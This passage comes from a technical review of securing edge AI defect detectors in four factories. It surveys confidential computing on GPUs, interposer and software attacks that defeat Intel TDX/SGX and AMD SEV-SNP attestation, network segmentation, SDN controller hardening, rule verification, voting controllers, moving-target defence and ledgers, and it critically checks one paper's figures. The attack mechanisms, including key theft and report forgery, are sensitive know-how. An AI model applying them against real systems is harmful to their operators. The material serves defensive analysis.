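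Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how NVIDIA extends the protected region to the GPU and encrypts the link between it and the main processor. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the earlier H100 did not protect the GPU's own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. Newer GPUs encrypt both.

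Most of the extra time on an H100 comes from encrypting data on its way to the GPU. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured an overhead below 7 per cent for most typical requests to a language model. At 7 per cent, the plants' 30-millisecond detector would take about 32 milliseconds, well within the limit. The overhead could be larger for a detector, though, because a picture contains much more data than a typical question and the calculation that follows is short.

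According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a user still has to trust AMD, its firmware, the cryptography, and whoever physically hosts the running machine. This last assumption is odd in a cloud, where one company usually both owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor. The user has to trust that company not to attach anything to the memory, even though they don't trust it as the hypervisor's operator.

### Attacks through the memory slot

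In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that an attacker could cheaply violate that assumption with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Disclosed | Memory type | What the interposer does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Reads encrypted traffic | A key for signing false SGX reports |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory | Secrets from protected memory |
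| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Reads encrypted traffic | A key for signing false SGX and TDX reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Discards data on its way to memory | Access to protected memory and false TDX reports |

The attacks that read traffic work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An attacker can therefore recognize a value without decrypting it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this to steal the key that an Intel machine uses to prove its reports are genuine. To sign something, the program repeatedly looks up entries in a table, and parts of a secret number determine which entries it reads. The attacker first learns what each encrypted entry looks like and then watches which ones the program reads. If the table has 16 entries, each lookup reveals four bits, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit secret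 number, which the attacker can use to calculate the key.

With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report about any machine they liked. They also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running programs without any protection. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. WireTap was similarly cheap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the work involved at under 45 minutes, and describes how WireTap's developers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and received the network's secret seed.

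*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness, which is that the processor can check that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is the latest version. The attack uses an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that causes an error in a write command and then suppresses the error message. The memory module discards the command and the old data stays in place, without the processor detecting it. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the interposer.

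On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used old data to gain access to any address in memory. They could then switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success. They could also start their own virtual machine, overwrite its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one, and obtain a valid report. If one of the four plants' edge servers used TDX, an attacker could get the detector's decryption key because the key server would accept the forged report. TDX has an optional, stronger mode that prevents the debug attack but not the forged report. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier attacks that changed memory contents worked only on the older DDR4.

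### What the makers replied

Intel maintained in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by encrypting the same data differently each time, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued it, partly because of performance. The paper considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic.

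The makers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where few people can open a server, but much less reassuring for a cabinet in a factory. Trusted execution is therefore weakest where physical access makes it most attractive. It still helps there, because a thief who could otherwise copy a file needs an interposer, control of the software and considerable skill.

According to Chuang and colleagues, some operators now check that a processor is in a secure location, or accept only particular processors. If the company accepted only its own four processors, it would reject reports from other machines, but an interposer in one of its own cabinets would still work. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of some of its chips for AI at the edge, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These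 are different products from the server processors that the researchers attacked.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that uses only software and needs no physical access. It changes the routing inside the processor so that the security processor writes to a device under the attacker's control instead of to memory. The startup checks still succeed, but important protections never take effect, and a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) can then read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another software attack on AMD processors, which recovers protected data from the processor's cache. AMD assigned it a CVE number. Both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and SEV-SNP is meant to protect against an attacker who has that control.

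### Zero trust and segmentation

Attestation and trusted execution protect individual machines. Segmentation secures the connections between them by dividing the network so that each machine can reach only the others it needs. Zero trust goes further and does not assume that anything inside the network is safe, so a machine must prove its identity and permission with every request.

Suppose a plant has 20 office computers, ten cameras, an edge server and one sorting machine. In an undivided network, any of these 32 machines can try to connect to any other, which gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. Separating the offices from production removes 240 of them. Among the 12 production machines, only 11 of the 66 pairs need to communicate: each camera with the edge server, and the edge server with the sorting machine. If the network blocks the other 55, an infected office computer cannot reach the cameras,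 and a compromised camera can attack only the edge server.

That last route has to stay open because it carries the pictures. Segmentation also can't stop an inspector's account from uploading false labels if the account has permission to upload labels.

Checking every request takes computing power, which small devices lack. Sen and Dasgupta suggest light protections on sensors and heavier ones on gateways. In the four plants, the edge server could check certificates and permissions for the cameras, but an intruder in that server could then impersonate all ten cameras.

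Microsoft's guidance applies a similar principle to the output of a model. The model may recommend an action, but an ordinary program outside the model decides whether to allow it, using fixed rules about which actions are permitted and how often. Microsoft stresses that this doesn't make every permitted action safe. The four plants could add a rule that the program stops the belt and calls someone after 10,000 parts in a row without a rejection. If one part in a thousand is faulty, that should happen only about once in 22,000 such runs. The rule would catch an intruder who suppresses every "defective" message, but not one who lets through only one kind of crack.

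In a software-defined network, the controller usually enforces segmentation, so an intruder who captures it can make all 496 pairs reachable again. Checks that the machines carry out themselves, such as passwords, certificates and signatures on the weights, still work, but only if the controller can't issue certificates or change permissions. The company should therefore keep its identity service on a separate machine with separate administrators.

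### Hardening the controller

In February 2026, after intruders had added false peers to Cisco's SD-WAN controllers, the NSA and its partners advised operators to first collect logs and snapshots of their SD-WAN systems, then install all updates and search for signs of intrusion. Collecting the evidence first makes sense because an update may overwrite it.

The agencies also told operators to follow Cisco's hardening guide:

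| Measure | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Put the control components behind a firewall and isolate their management interfaces | Reaching the controller from the internet or an office computer |
| Replace the self-signed certificate on the Manager's web page | Deceiving an administrator with a false login page |
| Use a separate key for each pair of devices | Reading all the tunnels with one stolen key |
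| End idle sessions as soon as practical | Taking over a session that an administrator left open |
| Send logs to another machine | Hiding an intrusion by deleting files on the controller |

The right-hand column is inferred from how the measures work. Remote logs would have helped in the case Google's investigators described, where the intruder deleted files.

The measures rely on the remaining permitted connections being trustworthy. They don't stop an intruder at a permitted address who has a stolen certificate or exploits an unknown flaw. The advisory gives no figures for cost or effectiveness. But most of the measures need only an administrator's time, and they address attacks that have happened, so the company should probably start with them.

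### Checking forwarding rules

Even if an intruder captures the controller, a separate program can examine its commands. Khurshid, Zou and colleagues (2013) built such a program, *VeriFlow*, which sits between an SDN controller and its switches. Whenever the controller adds, changes or deletes a rule, VeriFlow works out which packets the change affects, traces where they would go and checks the result against the operator's conditions. Typical conditions are that no packet travels in a loop and that two groups of machines remain separate.

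For example, the company could require that pictures from a camera go only to the edge server. If an intruder in the controller writes a rule that sends the pictures to an office computer, VeriFlow can report the rule or block it before it takes effect. In tests with an emulated network and recorded routing data, each check took hundreds of microseconds. At 0.5 milliseconds per rule, a path across three switches would take 1.5 milliseconds longer to set up, and later packets wouldn't be delayed.

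These tests measured speed and the ability to find faulty rules, not resistance to an intruder. The checker has to run on a different machine from the controller, or the intruder may switch it off. The checker also accepts any rule that meets every condition. If the operator has set no limit on route length, an intruder can send a plant's results on a detour that makes them arrive too late. CrossCheck compares measurements from several points in a network to examine what the controller receives, while VeriFlow examines what the controller sends out.

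### Controllers that outvote each other

Another way to limit a captured controller is to have several controllers make each decision, instead of keeping the others mainly as backups. In *MORPH*, Sakic, Đerić and Kellerer (2018) have switches compare the controllers' answers. To tolerate *F*<sub>M</sub> malicious controllers and *F*<sub>A</sub> that have stopped working, the network needs

2*F*<sub>M</sub> + *F*<sub>A</sub> + 1

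controllers. One malicious controller therefore requires three in total, so that the two others can outvote it. Sakic and colleagues tested the system on an emulated network with up to 34 switches and 16 controllers, enough for five malicious controllers and five failed ones. Once the system has identified a malicious controller, it excludes it and needs fewer matching answers, which reduces the load and the response time.

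The benefit depends on whether the controllers fail independently. Suppose an intruder captures each of three controllers with probability 0.02 in a year. If these events are independent, the chance that the intruder controls at least two is

3 × 0.02<sup>2</sup> × 0.98 + 0.02<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.12 per cent

instead of 2 per cent for a single controller. If all three run the same software and the intruder gets in through a shared flaw, the chance is still 2 per cent. The company would need controllers from different makers, which then have to give identical answers to the same request. Voting also fails if every controller receives the same false map of the network, because they will all agree on the same wrong route.

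### Moving the target

Before attacking a machine, an intruder usually has to find its address. Moving-target defence keeps changing such details, so what the intruder learns soon becomes useless. *OpenFlow Random Host Mutation* (Jafarian, Al-Shaer and Duan, 2012) uses an SDN controller to give each computer a random virtual address and replace it often. The switches translate between virtual and real addresses, so the computers themselves don't have to change. In the paper's experiments, the method was effective against slow scans and worms that spread by scanning.

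The advantage is smaller than one might expect if the intruder just keeps trying. Suppose a camera has one of *n* possible addresses and the intruder probes *n* times. With a fixed address, a systematic search always finds the camera. If the address changes after every probe, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>

or about 63 per cent for large *n*. The more useful effect is that the address expires before the intruder can do much with it. The cost is extra work for the controller and the switches, which have to replace the translation rules each time.

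Changing addresses doesn't hinder an intruder who already controls a machine with a legitimate connection. A compromised camera can always find the edge server, since it has to send pictures there. A compromised controller is worse, because it assigns the addresses.

### What a ledger can and can't verify

A distributed ledger is a record that several parties keep jointly and that none of them can secretly rewrite. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one:

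*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, entry *i*)

If someone changes an old entry, every later hash stops matching. The participants keep copies and follow a procedure to agree on new entries. Sen and Dasgupta write that edge systems could record model updates, attestation results and configuration changes, but warn that reaching agreement adds delay and computation that may conflict with real-time limits.

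If an inspector labels a cracked part as sound, the ledger records the false label as reliably as a true one. The signature proves which account sent the label, but not that the label is correct. The company can later use the record to find which pictures came from that account and which versions of the detector were trained on them.

The four plants send 8,000 pictures a day to the cloud. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of these pictures total 256 kilobytes a day, which a ledger could easily store. But all four plants belong to one company, which could get nearly the same benefit from an ordinary chain of hashes if each plant regularly saved the latest hash. A ledger makes more sense when competitors train a model together and none of them wants another to keep the record.

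### Three layers for controllers in Kubernetes

Khan and Nanda combine several of these protections for SDN controllers that run in Kubernetes, a widely used container orchestrator. The first layer repeatedly hashes the controller's program files, compares the result with a stored value and quarantines a controller that doesn't match. The second layer encrypts and signs every message between nodes, and records it in a chain of hashes or a private ledger. The third layer is an autoencoder trained on normal traffic. Its alarm threshold starts at the average error plus three standard deviations and adapts to recent changes.

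The design was tested with the Ryu controller on three ordinary computers, connected to a small cluster on Amazon's cloud. The network was emulated. The experiment used 12,000 generated flows, of which 2,000 were floods, port scans or attempts to impersonate another machine's address. A random fifth of all the flows was used for testing.

| System | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
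| Snort, which looks for known patterns | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| Support vector machine, a simpler classifier | 81% | 85% | 87% |
| Autoencoder alone | 88% | 90% | 91% |
| Three-layer design | 95% | 97% | 98% |

With five legitimate flows for every hostile one, the design's precision of 95 per cent and recall of 97 per cent mean that it flags about 1 per cent of legitimate flows. Most of its alarms would therefore be false in a network where attacks are rare.

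All these figures describe traffic detection, which the third layer handles. Khan and Nanda report no experiment in which someone altered a controller's program or forged a message. They list their attestation success rate of 99.5 per cent and policy enforcement rate of 100 per cent among the simulation settings. If the attestation figure means that one check in 200 fails on an unaltered controller, checking once a minute would produce about seven false quarantines a day.

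The overhead is also unclear. The paper gives the interval between attestations as both one minute and one second, and the processor load of the first layer as both 7 and 12.4 per cent. The three layers' loads add up to 36 per cent, but the paper gives 18 per cent for the whole system. It describes the delay from signing and encryption as below 10 per cent, but its measurement at 3,000 tasks shows an increase from 90 to 120 milliseconds, or 33 per cent.

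Khan and Nanda assume that an attacker can intercept packets and compromise individual nodes, but can't gain full control of Kubernetes. An intruder with that control could replace both the controller's program and the stored hash. The first layer would probably also have missed the false peers in Cisco's networks, because adding a peer changes the controller's data but not its program files.

### The protections and the four plants

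In the table below, "tested" means that researchers tried the protection against that kind of attack in a laboratory or an emulated network. "Argued" means that the protection should help because of how it works, but the studies above didn't test it against that kind of attack. "Absent" means that the protection does nothing to stop the attack, even if it helps people investigate the attack later.

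The table lists no protection against false pictures or false labels. Both attacks deliver well-formed data over a permitted route, so the company has to catch them by testing the detector itself.

| Protection | False picture at a camera | Model stolen or altered in a plant | Intruder spreads to other machines | Intruder gets into the controller | Captured controller diverts traffic | False labels | Updates dropped or delayed |
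|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Absent | Argued | Absent | Argued | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Trusted execution | Absent | Argued; physical attacks defeat it | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Zero trust and segmentation | Absent | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued, for checks outside the controller | Absent | Absent |
| Controller hardening | Absent | Absent | Absent | Argued | Absent | Absent | Absent |
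| Rule checking | Absent | Absent | Argued | Absent | Argued | Absent | Argued |
| Replicated controllers that vote | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Tested | Absent | Argued |
| Moving-target defence | Absent | Absent | Tested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Distributed ledger | Absent | Argued, for altered models | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Three-layer design | Absent | Absent | Tested, for detecting scans | Argued | Argued | Absent | Absent |
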